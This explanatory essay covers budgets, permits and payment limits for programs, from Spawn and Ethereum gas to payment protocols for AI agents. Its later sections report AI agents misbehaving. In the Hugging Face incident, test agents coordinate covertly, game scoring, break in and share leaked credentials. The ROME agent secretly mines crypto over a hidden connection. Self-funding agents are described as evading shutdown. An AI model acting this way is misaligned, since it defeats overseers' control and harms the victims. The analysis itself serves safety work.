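When prices are unstable, a program's budget is a poor guide to how long it will run. In Spawn's three-bidder auction, 600 dollars would buy 100 slices at the average price, 75 at the highest and 200 at the lowest. These differences largely even out over a long job, but a short job, or one with a deadline, may have to buy at the current price. During the rush on Ethereum, the price of one operation would have paid for 33 two blocks earlier.

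Unstable prices could be dangerous if a program and the software that monitors it buy computing time in the same market. A sudden price rise might stop the monitor while the program, if better funded, keeps running.

Low prices, by contrast, can let a program run too long. A program in Spawn paid nothing when no one else bid, so even the smallest budget let it run for as long as it had no competition. A budget in money limits what the owner can lose, but limiting how long a program runs also requires a cap on processor time or operations, such as Ethereum's gas limit.

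## Can a prepaid budget limit what a program consumes?

A budget can limit how long a program runs only if running time always costs something. Suppose an owner gives a program a budget *B*, and no seller ever charges less than *p* for a slice of processor time. The program may start helpers, which may start helpers of their own. If they use *Q* slices between them, they pay at least *p* × *Q*. They cannot pay more than *B*, so

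*Q* ≤ *B*/*p*

With a budget of 100 and a minimum price of 2, the whole family of programs gets at most 50 slices. One program could use all 50, or ten helpers could use five each. The owner doesn't need to know how many helpers there are.

This holds only if the programs cannot create money, earn it, or run without paying. If they forge *F* units of money, earn *Y* and get *U* slices that nobody meters, the limit rises to

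(*B* + *F* + *Y*)/*p* + *U*

A prepaid budget does not limit a program's total consumption if the program earns as much as it spends. A program could also exceed its budget by forging money, and Spawn had no protection against this. In E, an object can use processing time that other objects in the same vat pay for.

The minimum price matters just as much. A lone bidder in one of Spawn's auctions paid nothing, so *B*/*p* set no limit. Spawn also let a job mark its own helpers as "friendly" so that they didn't count as competitors. A large job could therefore bid for many machines without raising its own price. When Waldspurger and colleagues put a single job on an otherwise idle network, it quickly spread to every available machine.

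A seller can restore the limit by setting a reserve price, below which it will not sell. If the reserve is 0.5 units per slice, a lone bidder with 100 units can buy at most 200 slices. But a machine may then stand idle when the only program that wants it can pay just 0.3.

Even then, the budget limits only total use. Fifty slices could mean one machine for 50 slices or 50 machines at once.

### The worms at Xerox

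Programs had spread out of control at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory years before Spawn. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs, called worms, that each ran on several of the laboratory's 100 or so Alto computers at once. Each part of a worm, called a segment, ran on its own machine and stored the intended number of segments. The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it.

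Users had some protection. A worm could not take over a machine that was running something else, and its code included no way to write to a local disk. But the limit on a worm's size was only a rule in its own program.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. The next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that each new copy crashed as it started. The worm never reached its intended size and kept looking for more machines, some of which were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp stopped it with a built-in emergency signal that ordered every copy to stop, which left 100 crashed machines around the building.

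A worm could also grow too large without any corrupted code. If a network fault separated the two halves of a two-segment worm, each half treated the other as lost and found a replacement, so there were four segments when the connection returned. Conserved money would have prevented such growth from continuing. If a worm has 20 units and a machine-hour costs 1 unit, its two halves can buy at most 20 machine-hours between them, whether or not they can communicate.

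A budget might not have prevented the overnight crashes, though. The worms used idle machines, which an auction like Spawn's would have provided for free. Even with a minimum price, the charge for processor time would have been small compared with the damage. If a segment ran for six seconds before crashing its machine, and processor time cost 1 unit per minute, 10 units would have paid for 100 crashes. To limit the damage, the owner would have had to charge for the machine until it worked again, or take a deposit.

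Shoch and Hupp instead wrote a separate program, the "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large. After the initial tests, their worms ran without trouble until someone stopped them, and one ran for more than a month.

### Telescript's permits

In the 1990s several groups built *mobile agents*, programs that move from one machine to another while running. A faulty agent could waste resources on a stranger's computer, where the agent's user might not notice. General Magic addressed this in its mobile-agent system, Telescript, by giving every agent a *permit*.

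*Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes General Magic's permits. A permit could withhold certain instructions from an agent, such as the one for creating other agents. It could also limit the agent's lifetime, its size and the amount of computation it used, which was called its allowance. According to *More crypto in real life* (1994), a mailing list post, Telescript measured this allowance in "teleclicks", and permits protected users from having to pay for an agent that "ran away".

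An agent could read its permit but not increase it. It had to share its allowance with any agents it created, so it could not gain extra computation by copying itself. Telescript blocked forbidden instructions, but it destroyed any agent that tried to exceed its lifetime, size or allowance.

The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of that part of the network could each set a permit, and the strictest limit applied. If they allowed 1,000, 500 and 300 teleclicks, the agent could use 300 there. When it left, the limits of its next destination replaced the local ones.

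White's sample program is a shopping agent that travels to a warehouse and waits for a product to become cheap enough. The warehouse lowers its prices by 5 percent each month, so the price of a $100 product falls below $90 after three months. The agent does almost no computing while it waits, so it uses little of its allowance. If the price never fell far enough, the agent would wait until it reached the limit on its lifetime.

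Before it goes shopping, the agent also restricts itself to 90 percent of its time and computation. Telescript notifies an agent that exceeds a limit it has set for itself, instead of destroying it, so the shopping agent can use the remaining 10 percent to return home and report what went wrong.

Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999) point out in *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* that hosts with different owners had to trust each other to reduce an agent's permit as the agent used it. They see permits as a limited kind of market, because an agent with plenty of memory but too little computing time could not easily exchange one for the other. They argue that money would work as a universal permit.

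### Electronic cash for mobile agents

Bredin, Kotz and Rus had already tried this at Dartmouth College with a system called D'Agents. Their paper *Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents* (1998) describes a design in which a user gives an agent electronic bills. Each bill is a few bytes of data with an amount, a unique number and a bank's signature. The agent uses the bills to buy processor time, memory, disk space and even areas of the screen from the machines it visits.

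Since an agent can easily copy a bill, the seller has to check that nobody has spent it before. A payment works as follows:

1. The agent gives the seller a bill, and the seller sends it to its own bank.
2. The seller's bank forwards it to the bank that issued it.
3. The issuing bank checks the bill and records it as spent.
4. The seller's bank gives the seller a new bill for the same amount.

Any other copy of the original bill is then worthless. An agent with no money left can no longer run. Bredin and colleagues expected hosts to have enough "charity" to send such an agent home, or at least to notify its home machine that it had died.

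The main advantage of a prepaid budget over local limits is that it has to last for the agent's whole journey. Suppose every host lets a visiting agent use up to 10 units of processor time. An agent that uses 1 unit on each host never breaks that limit and could travel forever. If it starts with 50 units of money and each unit of processor time costs at least 1, it has to stop after at most 50 hosts.

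A prepaid budget also limits denial-of-service attacks, in which someone uses up a machine's resources to keep other people out. At a price of 2 units per second, an attacker with 7,200 units can occupy a machine for an hour. If the price rises with demand, the attack ends sooner. The host's other customers would still have to wait, but Bredin and colleagues suggest that hosts would welcome such an attack for the revenue if prices were fair.

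They were less confident about metering. They thought counting every instruction would probably add too much overhead, while a flat fee for any amount of work would be easy to collect but inefficient. A flat fee also wouldn't limit consumption, because an agent could pay once and run indefinitely. They suggested looking for a compromise, such as a few standard packages of resources.

A host may also be able to read an agent's money, since the money is only data on the host's machine. The agent could instead open an account with each host and trust the host to deduct the right amounts. Small deposits would reduce the temptation to cheat. Overcharging or theft by a host doesn't let the agent consume more than *B*/*p*, but the agent's owner may get nothing for the money.

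The Dartmouth simulation tested how long agents had to wait, not whether running out of money stopped them. One server sold its services by second-price auction to eight clients, which all had enough money for everything they planned to buy. They differed in how much they were willing to pay for faster service. Bredin and colleagues estimated that a client would wait at least

(1 − ρ)/(ln ρ)²

in the model's units of time, where ρ is the share of the server's time taken by clients that pay more. If they take half of its time, the wait is about 1. At 90 percent it is about 9, and at 99 percent about 99. In the simulation, the client that offered least gave up after a few purchases. So *B*/*p* is a ceiling on what a program can use, and a program with a small budget may get much less.

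In *A Game-Theoretic Formulation of Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, Bredin, Maheswaran and colleagues (2000) later showed how to compute a stable set of bids for competing agents, meaning one in which no agent could do better by changing only its own bid. The result assumed that agents had perfect information about the future, which they would not have on a busy network.

### How Ethereum charges for computation

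Ethereum is the largest working system of prepaid computation. Its users store smart contracts on the blockchain and run them by sending transactions. Thousands of computers run every transaction to check the result, so a contract with an endless loop could stall them all. No general test can determine in advance whether a program will finish. Ethereum therefore charges gas for each instruction, and every transaction has a gas limit.

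An older programming language, Acore, had a similar unit called a *tick*, which let a program send one message. A program's sponsor could refuse to grant it more ticks. Waldspurger and colleagues considered ticks inflexible because each one allowed the same amount of computing however busy the system was. This is an advantage for limiting consumption, because the limit still holds when demand is low.

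Suppose a user sends a transaction with a gas limit of 60,000 and pays 20 gwei per unit of gas. The contract will store two new values. With the charges that Ethereum introduced in 2021, and ignoring smaller ones, the transaction runs as follows:

| Step | Gas charged | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets the limit | 0 | 60,000 |
| Ethereum makes its basic charge for a transaction | 21,000 | 39,000 |
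| The contract stores the first value | 22,100 | 16,900 |
| The contract tries to store the second value, which also costs 22,100 | 16,900 | 0 |

The gas runs out, so Ethereum stops the contract and deletes the first value too. The user still pays for all 60,000 units, or 0.0012 ether, because the computers have done the work. With a limit of 80,000, the transaction would have finished after using 65,200 units, and the user would have paid only for those.

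Ethereum meets the conditions for a firm limit unusually well. A contract cannot create gas, and it cannot use ether it earns during a transaction to buy more gas for that transaction. Any contracts it calls draw on the same limit. Since 2016, a contract that calls another has had to keep at least one sixty-fourth of its remaining gas. Like the shopping agent's 10 percent, this reserve lets the calling contract respond if the other runs out.

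Dishonest hosts are also much less of a problem, because every computer checks the same count. A single host cannot overcharge a program or let it run for free. This requires thousands of computers to repeat the same work.

### When an instruction is too cheap

The gas limit controls how much gas a transaction uses, but the computers that run it have to spend processor time and read from disk. If instruction *i* costs *g*ᵢ units of gas and takes *t*ᵢ seconds, a transaction with a gas limit of *G* can take as long as

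*G* × the largest value of *t*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ

The instruction that uses the least gas for the time it takes determines the longest a program can run on a given budget. Suppose an addition uses 3 units of gas and takes 10 nanoseconds, while a disk read uses 20 units and takes half a millisecond. One million units of gas would then cover about 3 milliseconds of additions or 25 seconds of disk reads.

In September 2016, an attacker exploited an instruction that looked up the size of another contract's code. The instruction cost only 20 units of gas, although it could require a slow disk read. The attacker's transactions used it about 50,000 times per block, at a total cost of about 1 million units of gas, and many computers needed 20 to 60 seconds to process a block.

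In October 2016 Ethereum raised the charge to 700 units. The same number of lookups would have needed 35 million units, several times as much as a block could hold. In 2021 Ethereum raised the charge to 2,600 for a transaction's first lookup of a particular contract.

Another attack in 2016 exploited a free instruction for deleting contracts. The attacker used it to create about 19 million empty accounts that Ethereum's computers then had to store. The October update also set a price for this instruction, and a November update made it possible to remove the empty accounts.

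These corrections did not make gas an accurate measure of resource use. In 2019 Daniel Perez and Benjamin Livshits found that the gas a contract used correlated very little with the processor time and memory it used, mainly because storage charges made up so much of the total. They also generated contracts that ran far more slowly than typical ones for the same amount of gas. A fixed list of charges can also become outdated as faster processors speed up additions and a growing database slows lookups.

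### Storage that costs nothing to keep

A contract pays for storage once, but Ethereum's computers may have to keep the data indefinitely. The price per year approaches zero the longer the data remain, so even a small budget can pay for an unlimited number of years. The budget still limits how much data a user can add, but the total amount stored keeps growing because nobody saves money by deleting old data.

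To encourage deletion, Ethereum originally refunded some gas to contracts that cleared values from storage. Users profited by storing meaningless values when gas was cheap and clearing them when it was expensive, using the refunds to pay for other work. The refund thus encouraged people to fill storage with junk, and in 2021 Ethereum reduced it from 15,000 units of gas per value to 4,800.

Rent would solve the problem more directly, as in Drexler and Miller's storage market, where an object that stops paying loses its space. Ethereum's developers worked on several rent proposals in 2018 and 2019. But one contract may hold the balances of thousands of people, and each would prefer that the others pay the contract's rent. Drexler and Miller had the same problem with retainer fees. Programmers had also written existing contracts assuming that storage was permanent, so evicting one contract could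 break others that depended on it.

The developers turned to other ideas, including *state expiry*, which would remove long-unused data from active storage but let users restore it later. By the end of 2025, Ethereum had adopted neither rent nor state expiry for contract storage.

Rollups have been able to buy temporary space on Ethereum since 2024. Computers on the network can delete the data after about 18 days, so the charge amounts to a price per day. For the first year and a half, however, the minimum price was one wei (10⁻¹⁸ ether) per unit. When demand was low, a rollup's budget for this space set practically no limit, and only the cap on each block limited its use. In December 2025 Ethereum introduced a reserve price tied to its ordinary base fee.

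## Does a limit on spending limit what an AI agent can do?

A spending limit controls how much an AI agent consumes, but the harm the agent can do also depends on what it can access. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its mailbox and a budget of 10 dollars. The agent's model costs 10 dollars per million tokens (the short pieces of text it reads and writes), so a 500-token email costs half a cent, or one two-thousandth of the budget. If that email sends the customer list to a stranger, the leak could cost the company 100,000 dollars.

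Let *h* be the most harm the agent can do in one step. If each step costs at least *p*, a budget of *B* pays for at most *B*/*p* steps, so

total harm ≤ *h* × *B*/*p*

A smaller budget reduces the number of steps but doesn't change *h*. To prevent the leak with a budget alone, the company would have to give the agent less than half a cent, which is too little for any useful work. If the company instead stops the agent from sending mail to outsiders, *h* falls and the agent can still spend its 10 dollars on the job.

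Prices don't help either, because they cover only harms that someone charges for, and the customers on the list don't sell anything to the agent.

### Where budgets work

When each step is nearly harmless, a budget prevents most of the harm by limiting the number of steps. An agent that retries a failing job all night at 20 cents a try will spend 2,000 dollars on 10,000 tries, while a budget of 50 dollars stops it after 250. If the agent starts copies of itself, they have to share the same 50 dollars.

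Budgets also make it easier to hold someone responsible when agents delegate work. If each helper has its own capped account, a person checking the bill can see which one cost ten times as much as the others and who gave it the job.

*On economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even an agent capable of catastrophic harm needs computing power, which somebody has to pay for, and that safety researchers underrate this constraint. The argument is strongest for harms that take weeks of computation to prepare, and weak for harms like leaking a customer list, which takes one email.

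Prices can also discourage harms that grow with quantity. If each email to an outsider cost a dollar, sending a million unwanted advertisements would cost a million dollars. The same charge would do little to stop an agent from sending one email with the customer list attached.

### Access, and the agoric reply

People who think access matters more than money would start from *h*. An agent that can't reach the customer list can't leak it, however much it spends. Miller and Drexler could accept this, because their design always relied on capabilities as well as money. A program needs both a reference to a service and the money to pay for it.

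The difficult cases are jobs that require a dangerous ability. An agent that answers customers' questions has to read their records and send mail to outsiders. A capability system can let the agent read only one customer's record at a time and send mail only to that customer's address, which makes *h* much smaller. But the system can't check whether the answer is true or whether a polite message is part of a fraud. Somebody has to judge the content, just as buyers in a market have to judge what they buy.

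### Payment limits in 2026

The simplest limit on an agent is a cap on tokens. The software that runs the agent counts them and stops it at the cap. This limits the cost of running the model, but an agent with a credit card could spend thousands of dollars while using few tokens.

Payment schemes for agents address that problem. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published one called x402 in May 2025, according to Spark's *x402*. The scheme uses reply code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but which had no standard use. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* reports that websites on its network send bots over a billion of these replies a day, and that many have no effect because there is no common way to pay.

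The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after open standards for agents, describes a payment as follows:

1. The agent requests a service.
2. The seller's server replies with the 402 code and its terms.
3. The agent's wallet, a separate program that holds the money, checks its spending limits and creates a proof of payment if it approves.
4. The agent repeats the request with the proof, and the server checks the proof and provides the service.

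The developer can also have a person approve the payment before the third step. Cloudflare lists an option called "upto" for services whose cost depends on use. The buyer authorizes a maximum, and the seller later charges for what the buyer used. Ethereum's gas limit works similarly.

The strength of these limits depends on which program enforces them. Nevermined, which sells a rival payment service, says in *Agentic Payments & Settlement* that Coinbase's tools can cap single payments and running totals and restrict who receives the money, but that some of these policies operate only in the buyer's own software. An agent can get around any cap enforced this way if it can change that software, or if it gets the wallet's secret key and pays through another program. Miller and Drexler raised the same objection to secure interpreters on insecure machines.

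Spark reports that Coinbase had counted 165 million x402 transactions by April 2026, worth about 50 million dollars in total, or about 30 cents each on average. Payments this small suit prepaid budgets, but they provide little experience of what happens when an agent makes an expensive mistake.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is mainly meant to prove that a person authorized a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. In the version Splunk describes, a signed "Intent Mandate" records what the user wants, under what conditions, and the maximum price. Two more signed records cover the exact contents of the purchase and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a linked Payment Mandate, and specifies which checks each party must make. Google has since donated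 the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets secure sign-in standards.

An AP2 mandate resembles a capability with a spending cap, but it covers only purchases. An agent with a 200-dollar mandate for a printer isn't authorized to charge 500 dollars to the user's card. It could still buy a bad printer for 199 dollars, or send the user's files to a stranger without buying anything.

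### Who pays when an agent overspends

AP2's mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but they don't settle who should bear the loss. Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* lists the user, the agent's developer and the merchant as candidates. Suresh, who leads work at the payments company Worldpay on purchases by agents, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the question remains largely undecided, even though Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all launched schemes for such purchases.

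Under existing law, the consumer may have to pay when an agent overspends. The US rules on electronic transfers hold a person who lets someone else use their card responsible even if the other person spends more than agreed. *Regulation and Compliance* argues that the same rule already applies to software agents. If that is right, someone who gives an agent a card number and tells it to spend 200 dollars could have to pay for a 500-dollar purchase. A signed mandate for 200 dollars would at least show the seller's payment company that the consumer had not authorized the other 300.

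The evidence may also be hard to use later. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar considers AP2 sound within a single transaction but objects that its mandates don't last beyond that transaction and the agent that created them. Returns, warranty claims and disputed charges often come weeks later, from another device or through another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of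 those then joined the attack. They were mostly looking for clues to how the test was scored so they could fake a pass.

Each agent had a budget, and some budgets lasted for days. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that agents with a larger allowance of tokens for reasoning were more likely to join the message board, which is the best evidence that smaller budgets would have helped. The task also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task and days of budget left had plenty of time to look for other ways to pass.

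But OpenAI had set some of the allowances very high so that it could measure the most its models could do. Lower allowances would have made the attack less likely and the test less informative.

The budgets limited the group less than they limited any one agent. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more budget left. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. METR found a few agents trading favors, but most of the help it describes was free, so a ledger of payments would not have recorded it. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased model. Drexler and Miller had expected copies of the same program to share in this way.

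The budgets may not have ended the attack either. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably stopped them. Hugging Face cut off access for the rest on July 13.

Metering the package store might have given an earlier warning. All agents shared the store for free, and on July 4 heavy use by agents in earlier runs caused an outage that led to a security investigation. After OpenAI restarted its tests, agents wrote about 1.2 million entries on the main board, most of them fragments of files. Metering each agent's use would have made the heaviest users easy to find.

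A warning only helps if someone acts on it, though. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

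Some of the most harmful messages cost almost nothing to send. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others, and no plausible charge per message would have prevented it.

Limits on access address the cause more directly than limits on spending. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct internet access, but they needed the package store for their work, and their permission to install packages also let them write entries that others could read. Miller's thesis defines a program's authority to include the effects it can cause through other programs, and by that measure these agents had far more authority than OpenAI intended. On July 6 OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the earlier messages, but two days later the agents had a new message board.

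A store that hid each agent's activity from the others would have closed that channel, and strict control of all outside connections would probably have prevented the attack. This assumes that the agents could not exploit flaws in the software enforcing the limits, but exploiting flaws was the task the test had given them. OpenAI's repairs to its research systems concern network access, isolation, monitoring and faster shutdown, rather than spending.

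Instructions may matter as well. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for Codex, its public coding agent, could cut the tendency to break into forbidden systems to less than 1 percent of its level under the test's simpler instructions. This approach uses neither a budget nor a capability limit. It changes what agents tend to do, so it doesn't replace a capability limit, which is supposed to hold whatever they try.

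### The mining agent at Alibaba

Another case tests budgets more directly, because part of the harm was the agent's use of computing power. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba caught an agent called ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency during training, which nobody had asked it to do. Mining earns digital money by performing large amounts of computation. The agent also opened a hidden connection to a computer outside the system.

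The researchers learned of this from firewall alerts and at first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting. The agent had diverted processors they had provided for its training.

A cap on the total cost of training would not have prevented this, since the team had already paid for the processors. If an agent gets 10 processor-hours for a task that needs 4, it can mine for 6 hours and stay within its budget. A budget of 5 hours would reduce the possible theft to 1 hour, but someone would have to predict how much time the task needed in order to set it.

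An agent could also use mining to get around a budget. If it could keep the proceeds, it could turn its owner's processor time into its own money and buy more time elsewhere. It would need an outside connection to collect that money, so a firm block on unapproved connections would have stopped both the mining income and the hidden link. The training environment was supposed to confine the agent but didn't, and the team responded by tightening the restrictions on the model.

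The account comes from the team that trained the agent, and Axios describes an attempt at mining. The account therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent could support itself by mining.

### Agents that pay their own way

An owner's budget stops working as a limit once an agent earns as much as it spends. *Self-Sovereign Agent (2026)* states the break-even condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*_inf + *C*_tool + *C*_cloud + *C*_tx + *C*_retry

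The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

Suppose an agent earns 12 dollars a day on average and pays 6 for the model, 1 for tools, 2 for servers, 0.50 in fees and 1.50 for failed attempts. Its costs are 11 dollars, so it gains 1 dollar a day. If its failures double, its costs rise to 12.50 dollars and it loses 50 cents a day. Savings of 30 dollars would then last 60 days. An unreliable agent may therefore run out of money even when customers like its work.

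Some developers say their agents already support themselves. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* describes Sovra, an AI cartoonist the company built, as growing its own funds and reinvesting its revenue without human help. According to EigenCloud's *Sovra*, the agent holds an auction every six hours and draws a cartoon for the highest bidder. A developer called Sigil has published open-source software for an agent that is supposed to pay for its own computer and, according to the project's description, "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

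These are the makers' own accounts of their products. An outsider could confirm them only by seeing every cost, including any the developer pays, and checking that customers are buying the work rather than the novelty. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026) rated 40 agent products already in use, gave them an average of 3.2 out of 5 for autonomy, and concluded that they are "still not true autonomous economic actors".

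Simulated agents did better in *AI Agent Economics (2026)*, where agents that needed energy to keep operating began to produce goods, trade and temporarily support each other without instructions to behave economically. This suggests scarcity is enough to start such behavior in a suitable environment, but the agents had no human customers to satisfy. *On economics of a s i agents* estimates that pairs of agents, one working and one checking, could plausibly become self-sustaining from late 2027. That forecast assumes METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete will continue, and METR could not get a robust measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

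An agent that covers its costs still needs somewhere to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent at this stage depends on a particular host or account, so the host can shut it down however much money it has. *On the loose* warns of the next stage, in which groups of agents spread across dozens of cloud companies and no single company can stop them all.

### Deposits and liability

A deposit puts a price on harm rather than on running time. It works like a performance bond, but it covers harm to anyone, not just a failed sale. Legal liability is similar, except that the owner pays after the harm occurs.

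Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of a harm *H* by *d*. An owner who has to pay for the whole harm saves *d* × *H* on average, so the precaution is worthwhile if *c* is less than that. But an owner who can lose at most *D* will take it only if

*c* < *d* × (the smaller of *H* and *D*)

Suppose a precaution costs 200 dollars and lowers the chance of a million-dollar harm by one in a thousand. If the owner is fully liable, the precaution saves them 1,000 dollars on average, so it is worth paying for. If the owner can lose only a 10,000-dollar deposit, it saves them only 10 dollars on average. The deposit would have to exceed 200,000 dollars for the owner to save money by taking the precaution.

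A small company faces the same weak incentive even without a deposit, because a court can't collect money that the company doesn't have. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Requiring a deposit of 200,000 dollars would solve the problem for this precaution, but it would exclude almost every honest newcomer, including the agent that earns a dollar a day.

Penalties on the agents themselves are weaker still. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would help the rest. One of these recruiters argued that its target had already lost any chance of a valid score. An agent in that position has nothing left to lose from a fine, so it makes more sense to charge the company that runs the agents.

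Someone also has to establish who did what. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They still had to rely heavily on AI agents they considered often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions the agents had faked, though all the fakes they found were small tests. Few victims could afford such an investigation, and it wouldn't be worth the cost for a loss of 10,000 dollars. Records of payments and actions would be cheaper to use as evidence if the agents couldn't tamper with them.

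An insurer can cover a million-dollar loss that would bankrupt an agent's owner, and can charge less to owners who restrict their agents' access. To set that price, it needs a history of similar losses, which hardly exists for AI agents. A large enough disaster could also exceed the insurer's own assets, in which case the insurer has the same weak incentive to prevent it as an owner with few assets.

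## Who controls a market of AI agents?

A company that runs an AI agent can limit the agent's access, cap its budget and switch it off. Nobody has that power over a market in which thousands of companies' agents trade with each other. The market could crash, or more and more of its output could go to machines instead of people, even if every agent stayed within its owner's limits.

Miller and his co-authors rely on voluntary trade among many independent owners to keep a market of AI agents useful. Researchers at Google DeepMind want people to design the market's rules in advance and partly separate it from the ordinary economy. Others warn that people could lose control even if every trade were voluntary and nobody broke a rule.

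### The marketplace of mind

In "The marketplace of mind", a part of *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler argue that a large agoric system would in a sense be intelligent as a whole, even if many of its programs were not. Their model is human society, where the computer industry, only a small part of the whole, achieves more than any individual could.

They measure intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it does so. A market works toward goals that individuals set and pay for, much as someone taking an intelligence test works toward goals set by the tester. The market's members have goals, but the system as a whole typically has none. On this account, nobody controls the market, but people direct it through what they buy.

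A market of AI agents works best if many people own the useful programs, which Miller and Drexler's method of charging per use would encourage. Suppose someone writes a simple program that relies on five sophisticated ones. If each of the five costs 100 per copy, the new program has to cost at least 500, even for a customer who needs it once. If each charges 0.10 per use, the customer pays 0.50 plus the new author's fee. Charging per use can therefore let specialists earn money from small contributions without joining a large company.

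Miller and Drexler add that software spread over many machines and owners is hard to steal. They compare stealing it to stealing a railroad rather than a car. They had human thieves in mind, but a program that broke into one machine would also get only part of the software.

In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson consider a world with advanced AI. Allison Duettmann heads the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit that Christine Peterson co-founded. Their chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, describes civilization as a game of voluntary cooperation that nonhuman players are beginning to join, and calls for a cooperative framework that can handle many kinds of intelligence with different goals. According to the closing chapter, Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, voluntary cooperation suits players who value different things.

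Duettmann published a simplified version of the book in 2024. Its last chapter acknowledges that it departs from the idea that order emerges without a central plan. The book proposes physical enforcement to protect voluntary cooperation from powerful technologies that can also do great harm. Someone would have to design and supervise that enforcement, which again raises the question of who has control.

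Separate owners also offer less protection if their agents think alike. If a thousand companies each owned an agent built on the same model, those agents might all make the same mistake or cooperate against their owners, much as copies of one model worked together in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Fencing off the agents' economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to form an economy whether or not anyone plans it. They call it a *sandbox economy*, which is more *permeable* the more it and the ordinary economy can affect each other. Unless something changes, they expect it to be unplanned and highly permeable.

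The "flash crash" of 2010 was a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the ordinary economy and cause widespread losses.

A separate currency could partly isolate the agents' market. Suppose agents trade in credits, and an exchange converts at most $100,000 worth of them a day. If the market crashed overnight, no more than $100,000 could leave it by morning, and people would have time to respond. Tomašev and colleagues don't want to isolate it completely, because agents that couldn't deal with people would be useless.

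No company can keep AI agents out of ordinary bank accounts alone. If one bank bars them, its customers can move to a bank that allows them, while everyone shares the risk of a crash.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to influence who starts with money. They borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone gets the same number of credits to bid for shared resources. The outcome is fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One buys processor time for 100, and the other buys access to a dataset for 60 and keeps 40. This outcome is fair if neither would want to swap. But a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly, or do more with the same processor time.

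### When agents combine

Markets could also produce abilities that no single agent has. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider how a network of narrower agents might together form an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. They call this a *patchwork* AGI. In a small example, four agents produce a report on a company that none of them could have produced alone: one finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyzes the trends, and a coordinator writes the report.

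This is close to the marketplace of mind, and Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's later work on AI services as a precedent. They depart from the 1988 account in arguing that a group of agents could act like a corporation, with aims that differ from those of its members. Miller and Drexler's theory allows for this, since they expected programs to form centrally directed firms. A market of many small firms may have no overall goal, but a firm that did most of the business could impose its goals on everyone else.

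To detect such a group, Tomašev and colleagues would look for agents that routinely solve problems none of them can solve alone, and for clusters that stay closely connected. They would also limit how much computing power any agent, group or owner could accumulate. They suggest that a market of agents might still be easier to govern than one powerful AI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions more easily than hidden reasoning.

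Under some of their rules, agents would pay for the harm they cause. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so the fee would be high for an entry that is 95 percent redundant and low for new, verifiable information. This seems to contradict Miller and Drexler's claim that computing resources need no equivalent of pollution control. Miller and Drexler could reply that the database's owner would set such a fee anyway, but that works only if the database has one owner who bears the harm, not if it is a commons.

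A small tax on every message between agents would discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 20 messages to book a hotel pays 2 cents, while one that sends a million pays $1,000.

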